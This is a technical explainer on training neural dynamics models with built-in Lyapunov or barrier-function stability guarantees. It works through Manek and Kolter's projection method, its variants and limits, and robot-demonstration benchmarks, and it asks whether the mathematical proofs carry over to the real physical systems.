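# Neural dynamics models built to be stable or safe, and whether the proof holds for the real system

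## What a proof about a learned model does and does not say

A dynamics model is a function that predicts how a physical system moves. It takes the system's current condition, such as the position and speed of a robot arm, and returns either the rate at which that condition changes or the condition one time step later. Engineers traditionally derived these functions from the laws of mechanics or chemistry. Many now train a neural network on measurements instead, but the network often predicts well near the measurements and badly away from them. One remedy is to build the network so that, for any values of its weights, its predicted motion always settles at a resting point or always stays within a set of permitted conditions. This gives a mathematical proof about the network, but it is harder to establish that the real robot arm behaves the same way.

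### A pendulum as a vector field

Two numbers determine what a pendulum with friction will do next: its angle x₁ from the hanging position and its angular velocity x₂. The pair x = (x₁, x₂) is its state. In units that make the constants equal to one, Li and Mitrai (2026), in *Learning interpretable and stable dynamical models via mixed-integer Lyapunov-constrained optimization*, write the law of motion as

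dx₁/dt = x₂,  dx₂/dt = −sin x₁ − x₂

where the sine is gravity and the last term is friction. The right-hand side, f(x), attaches an arrow to every state, giving the direction and speed in which the state moves. Such a field of arrows is a vector field, and a path that follows the arrows from some starting state is a trajectory. Where the arrow has zero length nothing moves, and the state is an equilibrium. The pendulum has one equilibrium hanging straight down and another balanced upright.

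For a real machine, nobody can write down f*, the right-hand side of dx/dt = f*(x). The engineer has a record of states and the rates of change observed at them, and trains a network by adjusting its weights until its output at each recorded x is close to the recorded dx/dt. Manek and Kolter (2020) trained on such pairs from a simulated damped pendulum in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, the starting point for most later work on built-in stability.

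### What stability means

An equilibrium is stable if, for any tolerance ε, there is a distance δ such that a trajectory starting within δ of the equilibrium always stays within ε of it. A pendulum's hanging position is stable even without friction, because after a small nudge the pendulum swings forever with the same small amplitude. An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if it is stable and nearby trajectories also converge to it, as they do when the pendulum has friction. It is exponentially stable if their distance from it shrinks at least as fast as a decaying exponential, m‖x(0)‖e^(−ct) for some positive constants m and c. The pendulum's upright position is an unstable equilibrium.

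The region of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting states from which the system converges to it. Stability is global if that region is the whole state space and local otherwise. A pendulum's hanging position, at angle zero, is only locally stable. If the pendulum starts exactly upright and at rest, it never comes down, and if it is spun hard enough, it comes to rest one or more full turns away, at an angle such as 2π or 4π. If angles that differ by full turns count as the same position, the starting states that don't lead to the hanging position form a set of zero area, and the stability is called "almost global". *Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks for Systems with Multiple Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2026) has a theorem of this kind for networks built around a learned energy function.

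### Two certificates

Proving stability directly from the definition would require following every trajectory for ever. A certificate is a function of the state that makes this unnecessary. The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) lists three common types: Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and contraction metrics (which prove that neighbouring trajectories approach one another). Most of the literature uses the first two.

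A Lyapunov function V is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along trajectories. By the chain rule its rate of change at a state x is ∇V(x)·f(x), which involves only the arrow at x. A claim about all future time therefore becomes an inequality to check state by state. In the form that most of these models use, it reads

∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ −αV(x), with α > 0.

V then loses at least a fixed fraction of its value per unit of time, so V(x(t)) ≤ V(x(0))e^(−αt). If V also lies between two multiples of the squared distance, c₁‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂‖x‖², the distance is at most √(c₂/c₁)·‖x(0)‖·e^(−αt/2), which is exponential stability. Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025) explain the geometry in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems*. ∇V is perpendicular to the level sets of V, so the inequality prevents any arrow from pointing out of a set {V ≤ c}.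 If the inequality holds only inside one such bounded set, the set is an inner estimate of the region of attraction.

The natural candidate for the pendulum is its energy, V = (1 − cos x₁) + x₂²/2. Its derivative, dV/dt = −x₂², is never positive, so the hanging position is stable. But the derivative is zero at the top of every swing, where the pendulum is momentarily still and V is not zero, so the energy satisfies the inequality above for no positive α. LaSalle's invariance principle still proves convergence, because the pendulum cannot stay at the top of its swing. Li and Mitrai nevertheless recovered this energy from a single simulated trajectory while requiring a positive α. They imposed the inequality at 400 sampled points, which can miss the turning points, so the condition may fail between samples even if it holds at every one.

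Barrier functions prove something else. A function h that is non-negative exactly on a set of safe states is a barrier function if

∇h(x)·f(x) ≥ −γh(x), with γ > 0.

Deep inside the safe set, h is large and the system may move toward the edge fast. The allowed speed falls as h falls, and at the edge, where h = 0, h may not decrease at all. Integrating gives h(x(t)) ≥ h(x(0))e^(−γt), so a trajectory that starts in the safe set never leaves it. Control theorists call such a set forward invariant. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) trace the idea to a theorem of Nagumo from the 1940s, by which a set is invariant if and only if h is non-decreasing on its boundary (provided ∇h does not vanish there).

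An upper limit c on the pendulum's energy V defines a good safe set, because h = c − V has the derivative dh/dt = x₂², which is never negative. A limit on the angle alone does not work, because a pendulum that reaches the limit while still moving outward will cross it. A set that an engineer would like to call safe may therefore not be invariant. A barrier function also does not establish where the system ends up, since a trajectory may circle inside the safe set forever. A Lyapunov function can establish safety if a set {V ≤ c} lies inside the safe set, but Ames and colleagues point out that this makes every smaller level set invariant as well, which is much more than safety requires.

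### A good fit does not bring the property with it

A network that closely fits a stable system is not guaranteed to be stable itself, as *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction* (Harting, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) states. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for a related property, passivity, which means that a system cannot give out more energy than it has stored or received. Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues recorded the output of a passive linear system with three state variables, without any noise, and fitted a linear model to it with a standard software toolbox. The model's fit on test data was 99.6%, but the model was not passive. This can happen because infinitely many models fit a given set of trajectories equally well, and only some of them share the real system's property.

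This matters most to people who use the model for more than one-step prediction. In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns a controller by practising inside the learned model. The model takes its own predictions as input for hundreds of steps, so a small spurious drift can grow until the predictions are useless. Sivaranjani and colleagues stress that many control design methods also provide guarantees only if the model has a property such as dissipation of energy. For a simulated pendulum with eight links, Manek and Kolter found that the error of an ordinary network kept growing over a long run, while that of their stable model fell towards the end. The late fall is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulated pendulum and the model both come to rest at the same place and so must eventually agree.

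### Searching for a certificate, or building one in

The older approach is to fit a model first and then look for a certificate. Manek and Kolter call finding a Lyapunov function for a known nonlinear system "often more an art than a science", and the task is especially hard for a trained network. Harting and colleagues review the available methods and report that those based on matrix inequalities become computationally demanding as the number of neurons grows and tend to greatly underestimate the region of attraction. *Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability* (2023) abandons this approach because of the "difficulty, if not infeasibility" of the search. A milder option is to add a penalty to the training loss whenever the Lyapunov inequality fails, which encourages stability at the training points but does not guarantee it anywhere.

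Another approach is to learn the Lyapunov function V and the dynamics together, and force the dynamics to satisfy the Lyapunov condition. This is easy because at each state the condition is a single linear inequality on the vector f(x). If the network's raw output violates the inequality, a correction layer replaces it with the nearest vector that satisfies it, a step known as projection. The one requirement is that the gradient of V is zero only at the equilibrium, and some network architectures ensure this for any weights.

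Training plays no part in that argument. Manek and Kolter gave both networks their software's default random weights and plotted the resulting dynamics before any training. The arrows already led to the origin from everywhere, as their theorem requires. The theorem assumes a certain architecture and bounded weights but nothing about the data, so its conclusion cannot depend on the data. If the same architecture were trained on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system whose equilibrium at the origin is unstable, the trained model would still be provably globally stable at the origin, and the proof's conclusion would be false of the oscillator.

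The guarantee still has value, but by itself it only reflects how the model was designed. To conclude anything about the machine from it, an engineer also needs prior knowledge that the machine is stable or a check against measurements.

### Three objects and two questions

The proof applies only to the constrained model f, which satisfies the certificate, and not to the real system f*, which produced the data. To show what the data would have supported without the stability condition, a separate network, the unconstrained twin, is trained on the same data without it. The nominal model, which is the constrained model's raw network output before correction, is a poor substitute for the twin. *Learning Stabilizable Deep Dynamics Models* (2022) points out that the nominal model does not itself represent the learned dynamics. Training adjusts it only so that its corrected output fits the data,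 and its uncorrected output may fit badly.

The Lyapunov condition need not reduce accuracy if the real system satisfies the inequality for the chosen α and some V that the network can represent, because the correction then leaves a perfect fit unchanged. The condition may even improve accuracy. Li and Mitrai tested their method on noisy data from a stable oscillator, and their constrained models predicted better than two baselines, one of which is close to the same method without the Lyapunov condition. If the real system does not satisfy the inequality, some error is unavoidable. Sivaranjani and colleagues warn that hard constraints can introduce a model bias that the engineer cannot control.

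Whether the proof holds for the real system depends on the residual r = f* − f, the difference between the real motion and the model's at a given state. Along the real system, V changes at the rate ∇V·f + ∇V·r, which is at most −αV + ∇V·r, so V still decreases wherever ∇V·r < αV. Errors along the level sets of V don't affect this condition, however large they are, but a modest error in a direction that increases V can violate it. *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates* (Pauli and Barreau, 2026) proves a similar result for a controlled system. The surrogate is stable by construction, and the actual system is stable if its discrepancy from the surrogate stays below a margin, which must be verified after training. Pauli and Barreau can verify this because they know the real equations. When a system is known only from data, as Li and Mitrai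 concede, a Lyapunov function for the learned model is not necessarily valid for the system.

The two questions can have different answers for the same model. For example, Manek and Kolter report accurate long-run predictions for the pendulum, but their model is globally stable by construction and the pendulum is not. At the upright position, the real arrow has zero length, but the model's arrow must have length at least αV/‖∇V‖ to satisfy the inequality. With V and α fixed, adjusting the nominal network cannot remove this error.

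Someone who sets out to build such a model meets the decisions roughly in this order:

1. How to make the network obey the condition, and what the correction does to its motion near the equilibrium.
2. What form V should take, and how fast it must decrease.
3. Whether the real system settles at one point from everywhere, or only from some region, or at several points, or on a cycle.
4. Whether the requirement is really convergence, or only that the system stay inside a safe set.
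5. If the system has control inputs, whether to learn the controller along with the model and the certificate.
6. How much accuracy the condition has cost, measured against the unconstrained twin.
7. Whether the certificate holds for the real system, and over which states.

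## Building a globally stable model by projection

Manek and Kolter, who presented their method at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2019, enforce the Lyapunov condition ∇V·f ≤ −αV with two networks. The nominal network maps a state x to a velocity f̂(x) without any restriction. The Lyapunov network maps the same state to a single number V(x). For every state, the model then runs these steps:

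1. Compute f̂(x), V(x) and the gradient ∇V(x). Deep-learning software obtains the gradient by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule through the layers of the network.
2. Compute the violation, ∇V·f̂ + αV.
3. If the violation is zero or negative, return f̂ as it is.
4. If it is positive, return the velocity nearest to f̂ that satisfies the condition.

Training compares the output of the whole procedure with the recorded rates of change and adjusts the weights of both networks together. V has no training target of its own.

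### The correction in closed form

Finding the nearest point of a set usually takes an optimisation routine. Here the permitted velocities form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to ∇V. The shortest path from f̂ to a flat boundary runs straight along the perpendicular, so f = f̂ − λ∇V for some positive λ. It ends on the boundary, where ∇V·f = −αV. Substituting the first equation into the second gives ∇V·f̂ − λ‖∇V‖² = −αV, and therefore λ = (∇V·f̂ + αV)/‖∇V‖². The function ReLU returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it merges steps 3 and 4 into one formula:

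f = f̂ − ∇V · ReLU(∇V·f̂ + αV) / ‖∇V‖²

Suppose V = x₁² + x₂², α = 0.1, and the nominal network outputs f̂ = (0.5, 1) at x = (1, 0), which leads away from the origin. Then V = 1 and ∇V = (2, 0), so the violation is 2 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.1. Dividing this by ‖∇V‖² = 4 and multiplying by ∇V gives a correction of (0.55, 0), which the model subtracts from f̂ to return f = (−0.05, 1). V now falls at the rate 0.1, which equals αV, and the velocity component along the circle V = 1 is unchanged. If the nominal output had been (−0.5, 1), V would already have been falling at the rate 1, and the model would have returned that output unchanged.

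The constant α therefore sets only a minimum rate at which V decreases. *Learning Dynamics Models with Stable Invariant Sets* (2020), which extends the method beyond single equilibria, uses the same formula with α ≥ 0. At α = 0 the formula only stops V from rising, which alone would let a trajectory circle the origin forever.

### A Lyapunov network with a single minimum

The projection formula divides by ‖∇V‖², so the gradient must be nonzero everywhere except at the equilibrium. At a second minimum of V, the formula would divide by zero, and a trajectory could get stuck there. An ordinary network could have extra minima or take negative values, so Manek and Kolter construct V to exclude both.

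The method starts from an input-convex neural network g, an architecture Amos, Xu and Kolter published in 2017. Its first layer is z₁ = σ₀(W₀x + b₀), each later layer is z_{i+1} = σ_i(U_i z_i + W_i x + b_i), and g(x) is the output of the last one. g is convex, or bowl-shaped, as a function of x because the weights in every U_i are positive and every activation σ_i is convex and never decreases. Each layer preserves convexity, since a sum of convex functions with positive weights is convex and remains so after adding a linear function of x and applying a convex function that never decreases. The weights W_i, which connect the input directly to each layer, may have either sign because a linear function is convex whatever its slope.

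A convex function has no separate local minima, but its lowest point can be anywhere. Searching for that point during training would be expensive, so Manek and Kolter subtract g(0) instead and add a small quadratic term:

V(x) = σ(g(x) − g(0)) + ε‖x‖²

The outer σ is a smoothed ReLU. It is zero for s ≤ 0, s²/(2d) for s between 0 and d, and s − d/2 beyond that. Softplus, the usual smooth substitute for ReLU, doesn't work here because it is positive at s = 0. With this σ, V(0) = 0 and V is at least ε‖x‖² everywhere. The first term of V is convex and has its minimum at the origin, so its gradient never has an inward component, and the quadratic term adds 2εx. Hence ‖∇V‖ ≥ 2ε‖x‖, so the gradient is zero only at the origin.

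The shift has a side effect that Manek and Kolter do not mention. Unless g has its minimum at the origin, some region touching the origin has g(x) < g(0). In that region the smoothed ReLU is zero and V is just ε‖x‖², so the condition becomes x·f ≤ −(α/2)‖x‖², and the Euclidean distance from the origin has to shrink. A real pendulum momentarily at rest at a small angle has x·f* = 0, so it has no inward velocity, but the model must give it an inward velocity of α‖x‖/2 if its state is in that region. The error is small if α is small, but more data from that region won't reduce it.

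Convexity also restricts the shapes that V can take. Manek and Kolter optionally pass x through an invertible network before g, which lets V be nonconvex. The term ε‖x‖² still uses the original x, though, so its gradient could in principle cancel the gradient of the term containing g at some state away from the origin. Their argument covers only the term containing g, so it does not rule this out.

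### The proof of exponential stability

The proof requires V to lie between two multiples of ‖x‖². The lower bound, ε‖x‖², holds by construction. For the upper bound, let L be the steepest slope of g, which is finite because the weights are bounded. Then g(x) − g(0) is at most L‖x‖. For an input s, the smoothed ReLU is at most s²/(2d), so V(x) ≤ M‖x‖² with M = ε + L²/(2d). This bound is one reason for smoothing the ReLU, since with an ordinary ReLU, V could grow in proportion to ‖x‖ near the origin, and no M would be large enough.

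With ε and M in the place of c₁ and c₂, the exponential bound derived earlier becomes

‖x(t)‖ ≤ √(M/ε) · ‖x(0)‖ · e^(−αt/2).

Manek and Kolter print the constant as M/ε, without the square root. Since M is at least ε, their inequality is still true, but it is weaker than necessary. With M = 10 and ε = 0.001, the constant is 100 with the root and 10,000 without it. Even the smaller constant gives a loose bound in the short run, because it allows a trajectory to reach 100 times its starting distance from the equilibrium before it comes back.

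### The formula near the equilibrium

At the origin, V and ∇V are both zero, so the correction is zero divided by zero. Whether this matters depends on the nominal network f̂, and the method does not ensure that f̂(0) is zero.

Suppose V = ‖x‖² and f̂ is (1, 0) everywhere near the origin. Just to the right of the origin, this velocity points outward, so the projection removes nearly all of it and f is close to zero. Just to the left, it points inward and already satisfies the condition, so f stays (1, 0). The model's velocity therefore jumps at the origin, where the model is supposed to settle. This jump violates local Lipschitz continuity, the standard condition guaranteeing that a differential equation has exactly one trajectory from each starting state. The condition requires that, near any state, the velocity change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved.

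Harting and colleagues raise this objection against recent general-purpose layers for enforcing constraints. If the constraint is a Lyapunov condition, those layers contain the factor ∇V/‖∇V‖², which diverges near the equilibrium, and Harting and colleagues conclude that the projected field is not locally Lipschitz. Manek and Kolter's formula has the same factor. As a general statement the conclusion goes too far, because the quantity that multiplies the factor can shrink just as fast. The conditions that Harting and colleagues prove for a related layer of their own show when it does. The nominal field must be zero at the origin, and its size relative to ‖∇V‖ must stay bounded nearby. (The imposed rate of decrease must meet a similar bound.)

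The first condition can be met with one line of code that replaces the nominal network h(x) with h(x) − h(0). The second condition then follows for Manek and Kolter's V, because if f̂ grows at most like K‖x‖, its ratio to ‖∇V‖ is at most K/(2ε). With smoothed activations throughout, the same proof works for their formula. However, the resulting Lipschitz constant can be of the order of 1/ε, so the velocity may still turn sharply near the equilibrium when ε is very small.

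### What training can and cannot correct

Write n for the unit vector along ∇V. Wherever the projection is active, the formula becomes

f = f̂ − (n·f̂)n − (αV/‖∇V‖)n.

The first two terms together are the part of f̂ tangent to the level set of V. The component of f̂ along ∇V cancels and is replaced by a value that depends only on V and α. In the worked example, the nominal outputs (0.5, 1), (5, 1) and (500, 1) therefore all give f = (−0.05, 1).

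If the recorded velocity at that state is (−0.5, 1), which easily satisfies the condition, the model's first component is wrong by 0.45. But lowering f̂₁ from 0.5 to 0.49 doesn't change the output, so the gradient of the loss with respect to f̂₁ is zero and gradient descent gets no signal to lower it. The output would change only once f̂₁ fell below −0.05. *HardNet* (2024) analyses this problem for a general closed-form projection layer. In the worst case, when the output violates as many constraints as it has dimensions, the whole gradient vanishes. With a single Lyapunov condition, that happens only if the state is one-dimensional. Otherwise, training loses the gradient in one direction out of n. In *HardNet*'s simulations, adding a second data point got training unstuck at the first, because the predictions at both depend on the same weights. A larger learning rate also helped. A dense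 dataset should therefore make training less likely to stay stuck, though neither remedy guarantees this for a particular state.

Training can still change V at such a state, since both n and αV/‖∇V‖ depend on V. V receives a training signal only at these states, because elsewhere f equals f̂, which doesn't depend on V. Once the condition no longer interferes with the fit at any data point, V stops changing. Many different functions V could satisfy this requirement, and training returns one of them.

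If instead the real velocity violates the condition for the current V, the model's closest match along ∇V lies on the boundary. Every nominal output beyond the boundary then gives the same loss, and the component of f̂ along ∇V is whatever the shared weights happen to produce. The gap between f̂ and f therefore does not measure the distortion, so the comparison needs an unconstrained twin. Harting and colleagues, whose layer cancels the same component at every state, first fit the nominal network to the trajectories alone, then train the whole model. With this approach, Manek and Kolter's model should at least start with the projection active only where the fitted field conflicts with V, though later updates can still move f̂ away from the fit.

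### The experiments and what the reviewers made of them

The state of a pendulum with n links consists of 2n numbers, an angle and an angular velocity for each link. Manek and Kolter used a nominal network with two hidden layers of 100 units and a Lyapunov network with two hidden layers of 60. They trained the model on pairs of states and rates of change from a simulator, ran it for about 1,000 steps, and compared its angles and velocities with the simulator's. They repeated this for pendulums with up to eight links. The only baseline was an unconstrained network, and the eight-link result described earlier comes from this comparison.

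In the second experiment, Manek and Kolter generated video. They used a variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses an image into a short code and another reconstructs the image from that code. They trained the autoencoder and the stable model together on pairs of successive frames, with the stable model predicting the next frame's 320-dimensional code. To generate a video, they encoded one frame, ran the stable model forward from there, and decoded every step. The stable model continued to produce realistic frames over long runs. When they used an unconstrained network instead, the codes quickly diverged and the video froze.

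This shows that the projection can be trained inside a much larger system, one whose state is far too big for any classical search for a Lyapunov function. It is weak evidence of accuracy, since Manek and Kolter present sample frames but no error measurement. The theorem implies that every trajectory converges to the origin, so the stable model's video must eventually settle into a single image. The printed training loss uses f as a map from one code to the next, but in the theorem f is a rate of change.

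The four NeurIPS reviewers of Manek and Kolter's paper praised the idea and the theory but criticised the experiments. One called the domains toys and said there were no baselines. Another noted that the only comparison was a naive network, and suggested penalising the network's Jacobian (its matrix of derivatives), clipping its weights, or using one of the penalty methods the paper cites. A third wanted error bars and the number of starting states for the pendulum plots, the pendulum's equations and damping factor, and a description of how the training set was collected. This reviewer also asked what would happen with noise, with a system that has no equilibrium, and with a link that starts upright. The last question is a good one, because the upright position is where the model's global stability does not hold for the pendulum.

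In 2026, Harting and colleagues gave the method a harder test, using three two-dimensional systems that are only locally stable. One was the Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time, whose origin attracts trajectories only from a bounded region. On its stiffer version, Manek and Kolter's model had a median relative error along trajectories of 0.653, against 0.078 for Harting and colleagues' own locally stable model. On a model of two coupled power generators, Manek and Kolter's model was more accurate, with an error of 0.002 against 0.014. Harting and colleagues explain that a small change to the generators' vector field makes it globally stable, so forcing global stability on it reduces accuracy only slightly.

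### Why the proof need not survive numerical integration

A computer has to follow a vector field in discrete steps. The simplest scheme, forward Euler, takes the velocity at the current state, moves in a straight line for a time step h, and repeats from the new state. Ehrhardt and colleagues give two examples of how this can fail. Under dx/dt = −x every trajectory decays to zero, but each Euler step multiplies x by 1 − h, so for h above 2 the computed values grow in magnitude. A frictionless oscillator conserves its energy, but each Euler step multiplies the energy by 1 + h². With h = 0.1, the computed energy after 1,000 steps is about 21,000 times the true value.

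The same happens to a projected model. At x = (1, 0) the worked example gave f = (−0.05, 1), and one Euler step of size h leads to (1 − 0.05h, h), where V = 1 − 0.1h + 1.0025h². V falls only if h is below about 0.0998. A step of 0.5 raises it by 20%, although the velocity satisfies the Lyapunov condition exactly, because the condition controls only the term in V proportional to h. The velocity here is almost tangent to the circle V = 1, and a straight step along a tangent ends outside the circle.

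For V = ‖x‖², wherever the projection is active, V falls over a step only if the step size h is below αV/‖f‖². If the nominal network is zero at the origin, ‖f‖² and V shrink together there, and some fixed step is short enough. If it isn't, V goes to zero but ‖f‖ does not, so no fixed step is short enough close to the origin. The repair at the equilibrium therefore matters for the numerical solution too.

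*Let the Dynamics Flow* (Pérez-Dattari, Leiva and colleagues, 2026) builds the integrator into the constraint. The method learns robot movements from demonstrations, and its V is the squared distance from the goal in a space that another network constructs. An Euler step brings the state closer to the goal at the origin if ‖x + hf‖ < ‖x‖. Dividing by h gives ‖f + x/h‖ < ‖x‖/h, so the permitted velocities form a ball with centre −x/h and radius ‖x‖/h. The ball lies inside the half-space of the continuous-time condition and fills it as h goes to zero. In the worked example with h = 0.1, the centre is (−10, 0) and the radius is 10, so f = (−0.05, 1) lies just outside. Projecting onto the ball gives a guarantee about the steps the computer takes, but only for this integrator and step size.

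### Models that predict the next state

Many machines record their state at fixed intervals, so the natural model predicts the next state directly, x_{t+1} = f(x_t). Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Almost Surely Stable Deep Dynamics*, adapted the idea to this setting by requiring V(x_{t+1}) ≤ βV(x_t), with β between 0 and 1; they used 0.99. The next state must then lie in a sublevel set of V, whose boundary is curved, so the half-space formula no longer applies. In an appendix on a chaotic system, they try using the gradient of V to remove the outward part of each step, but state that this model "does not guarantee stability".

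Their main method instead scales down the prediction. If the nominal next state f̂(x_t) violates the condition, the model multiplies it by γ = βV(x_t)/V(f̂(x_t)), which is less than one. For a convex V with V(0) = 0, V(γy) ≤ γV(y), and setting y = f̂(x_t) gives V(x_{t+1}) ≤ βV(x_t).

The rule often shortens the prediction more than it needs to. With V = ‖x‖² again, x_t = (1, 0) and a nominal prediction of (1.1, 0.5), V at the nominal prediction is 1.46. Then γ = 0.99/1.46 = 0.678, and V at the new state is 0.67, although 0.99 would have been enough. For this V, doubling the nominal prediction halves the corrected one.

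The second version of the method removes the excess. It searches for the factor γ* at which V(γ*f̂(x_t)) equals βV(x_t) exactly, which is 0.823 in the example. The search uses Newton's method and falls back on repeatedly halving the search interval whenever Newton's method leaves it. V need not be convex as long as it increases along every ray from the origin, and the resulting model is locally Lipschitz. Training differentiates through the solution of the equation, so it does not need to store the search steps. Lawrence and colleagues report that this version runs about 1.5 to 3 times slower. The search also stops at a finite tolerance. By their analysis, the model remains stable if the error in V is at most (1 − β)V(x_t). This limit shrinks to zero at the equilibrium, so any fixed tolerance on V is too loose close to the equilibrium.

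They compared the versions on a two-dimensional system with a known non-quadratic Lyapunov function, training on trajectories from a 14 × 14 grid of starting states. In the sample trajectories, both models that relied on convexity strayed from the true path, while the model with the search followed it more closely.

### Adding noise

For noisy systems, Lawrence and colleagues replace the nominal network with a mixture density network, which outputs a probability distribution for the next state as a weighted sum of bell curves. They apply the correction to the mean, so that V falls from one mean to the next. Noise can still push the state away from the equilibrium, so the theorem also requires the largest variance to be proportional to V at the mean, which makes the noise vanish as the state approaches the equilibrium. Some systems meet this condition, including the stochastic differential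 equation in their main noisy experiment. The condition excludes machines that keep vibrating at rest and systems with constant measurement noise in the recorded state.

Despite the paper's title, the theorem guarantees only that the noisy state's expected squared distance from the origin stays as small as one likes if the system starts close enough. Almost-sure convergence applies to the sequence of means. In the noisy experiment, Lawrence and colleagues trained on trajectories of only 10 steps and tested on 20 new starting states, and they report that the stable model outperformed an ordinary mixture density network. Because the data were pairs of successive states and did not include the previous mean, they trained the model to make V at the new mean fall relative to V at the observed state. They concede that using the observed state in place of the previous mean does not necessarily ensure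 stability over an entire simulated run.

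## Choosing the form of the Lyapunov function

A real system can be stable even if the chosen architecture cannot represent any Lyapunov function V that decreases along the system's trajectories. The constrained model then cannot fit the data exactly.

### A stable system with the wrong V

In the system dx/dt = Ax with A = [[−1, 4], [0, −1]], both eigenvalues of A are −1, so every trajectory converges exponentially to the origin. At the state (1, 1), the velocity is (3, −1).

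Suppose the nominal network has learned this field perfectly and V is the squared distance from the origin, x₁² + x₂². Let α = 0, so that the condition only stops V from rising. At (1, 1), the true velocity is (3, −1) and ∇V = (2, 2), so ∇V·f̂ = 6 − 2 = 4. The projection subtracts 4/8 of ∇V, or (1, 1), and returns (2, −2). The error is 45% of the true speed.

That state is one of many where the squared distance rises. They fill the wedge from the origin between 15° and 75° to the x₁ axis, and the wedge opposite it, which together make up a third of the plane. The real trajectory from (1, 1) moves out from a distance of 1.41 to 1.95 before it converges.

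With V = x₁² + 8x₂², the gradient at (1, 1) is (2, 16) and ∇V·f̂ = 6 − 16 = −10, so the projection leaves the velocity alone. At a general state the Lyapunov condition becomes

(2 − α)x₁² − 8x₁x₂ + 8(2 − α)x₂² ≥ 0,

which holds everywhere if α ≤ 2 − √2. For any α up to 0.58, then, this V leaves the whole field unchanged.

The same calculation with a weight p in place of 8 allows any α up to 2 − 4/√p. A weight of 100 allows 1.6, and no finite weight allows 2. But the exponential bound on the distance contains the factor √p, so a faster certified rate also permits a larger overshoot. If V lies between two multiples of the squared distance, an α above twice the real system's slowest rate of convergence distorts the model whatever the shape of V. A small α is safer, since the convergence proof holds for any positive value.

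### The converse theorem

Converse Lyapunov theorems guarantee that a suitable V exists in this example. If an equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable and f is locally Lipschitz, there is a smooth V that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, grows without bound with distance from the equilibrium, and decreases along every trajectory except the one that stays there. If the convergence is exponential and the derivatives of f are bounded, V can also lie between two positive multiples of the squared distance to the equilibrium and satisfy dV/dt ≤ −αV for some positive α.

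In the exponential case, the standard proof constructs V(x) by integrating the squared distance from the equilibrium along the trajectory that starts at x, over a long enough time. For the matrix example, integrating over all future time gives V = 0.5x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 4.5x₂². This construction requires the trajectories of the real system, which are what the engineer is trying to learn.

The theorem also leaves the shape of V open. For a stable linear system some quadratic V always works, but a nonlinear system may need a V that is neither quadratic nor convex. Ahmadi, Krstić and Parrilo published a striking example in 2011:

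dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂,  dx₂/dt = −x₂.

For the system ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂, the function V = ln(1 + x₁²) + x₂² proves that the origin is globally asymptotically stable. Ahmadi and his co-authors showed that no polynomial V can prove this, and no convex V can either. If a convex V decreases in the direction of the velocity f(x), it must be higher at every point directly behind x, so V(x − f(x)) > V(x). At the state (x₁, 2), the velocity is (x₁, −2), so x − f(x) = (0, 4) for every x₁. V(0, 4) would therefore have to exceed V(x₁, 2) for every x₁. This is impossible because a convex function whose only minimum is at the origin grows without limit as x₁ does.

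The argument also shows that an input-convex network with its minimum at the equilibrium cannot decrease along a real velocity that points directly away from the equilibrium, because a convex function never decreases along a straight line leading away from its minimum. V can still decrease while the state moves farther from the equilibrium, as in the matrix example, provided the velocity is at an angle to that line.

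### Robot demonstrations as a test bed

Researchers in robot learning from demonstration met this problem years before the projection method appeared. A person guides a robot arm to a goal a few times, a program fits a velocity field f to the recorded positions and velocities, and the robot then follows f. The task requires convergence to the goal, so nobody has to establish whether f* is stable. The model generates the planned motion, so the proof applies directly to that plan, though the arm's low-level controller must still track it. Only the model's accuracy remains in dispute.

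The first widely used method was SEDS, the stable estimator of dynamical systems, which Khansari-Zadeh and Billard published in 2011. With the goal at the origin, the velocity f(x) is a weighted average of linear fields A_k x, with weights from Gaussians fitted to the demonstrations. SEDS requires A_k + A_kᵀ to be negative definite for every k. This makes x·f(x) negative away from the goal, so the squared distance to the goal is a Lyapunov function.

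It also means that the robot must get closer to the goal at every moment, which an arm reaching around a box cannot do. *Generation of Conservative Dynamical Systems Based on Stiffness Encoding* (Hou, Bai and colleagues, 2024) points out that SEDS accurately reproduces only motions whose distance to the goal falls monotonically. Adding more Gaussians does not remove this limit. SEDS cannot even represent the linear system above, because A + Aᵀ has an eigenvalue of +2.

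Researchers call the conflict the "accuracy vs stability dilemma". In *An Energy-based Approach to Ensure the Stability of Learned Dynamical Systems*, Saveriano (2020) measured it on 26 motions, with three demonstrations each, from the LASA handwriting data, a standard collection of two-dimensional pen strokes that end at a common point. In the table, the area error is the area between the demonstrated and reproduced paths, the velocity error is a root mean square, and all values are means over the motions.

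| Method | Source of the guarantee | Area error (mm²) | Velocity error (mm/s) | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEDS (2011) | squared distance | 1022 | 48.4 | 16.3 |
| FDM (2016) | warp to a linear system | 550.5 | 31.4 | 0.08 |
| τ-SEDS (2015) | squared distance after a warp | 537.0 | 27.1 | 25.3 |
| C-GMR (2017) | contraction | 496.7 | 14.0 | 0.1 |
| CLF-DM (2014) | weighted sum of asymmetric quadratics | 460.7 | 14.1 | 2.3 |
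| ESDS (2020) | squared distance plus an energy tank | 431.5 | 15.8 | 0.08 |

The most informative comparison is between SEDS and CLF-DM, because both use the same kind of regression with four to seven Gaussians. CLF-DM, which has a more flexible V, has less than half the area error of SEDS and a 71% lower velocity error. Not all of this is due to V, because Saveriano stopped SEDS after 500 iterations but allowed CLF-DM 1,500, and CLF-DM corrects velocities after fitting, whereas SEDS constrains the fit itself. FDM was also at a disadvantage, since it can learn only from an average of the demonstrations. Saveriano reports that C-GMR's motion is badly deformed outside the region of the demonstrations, which its low errors don't reflect.

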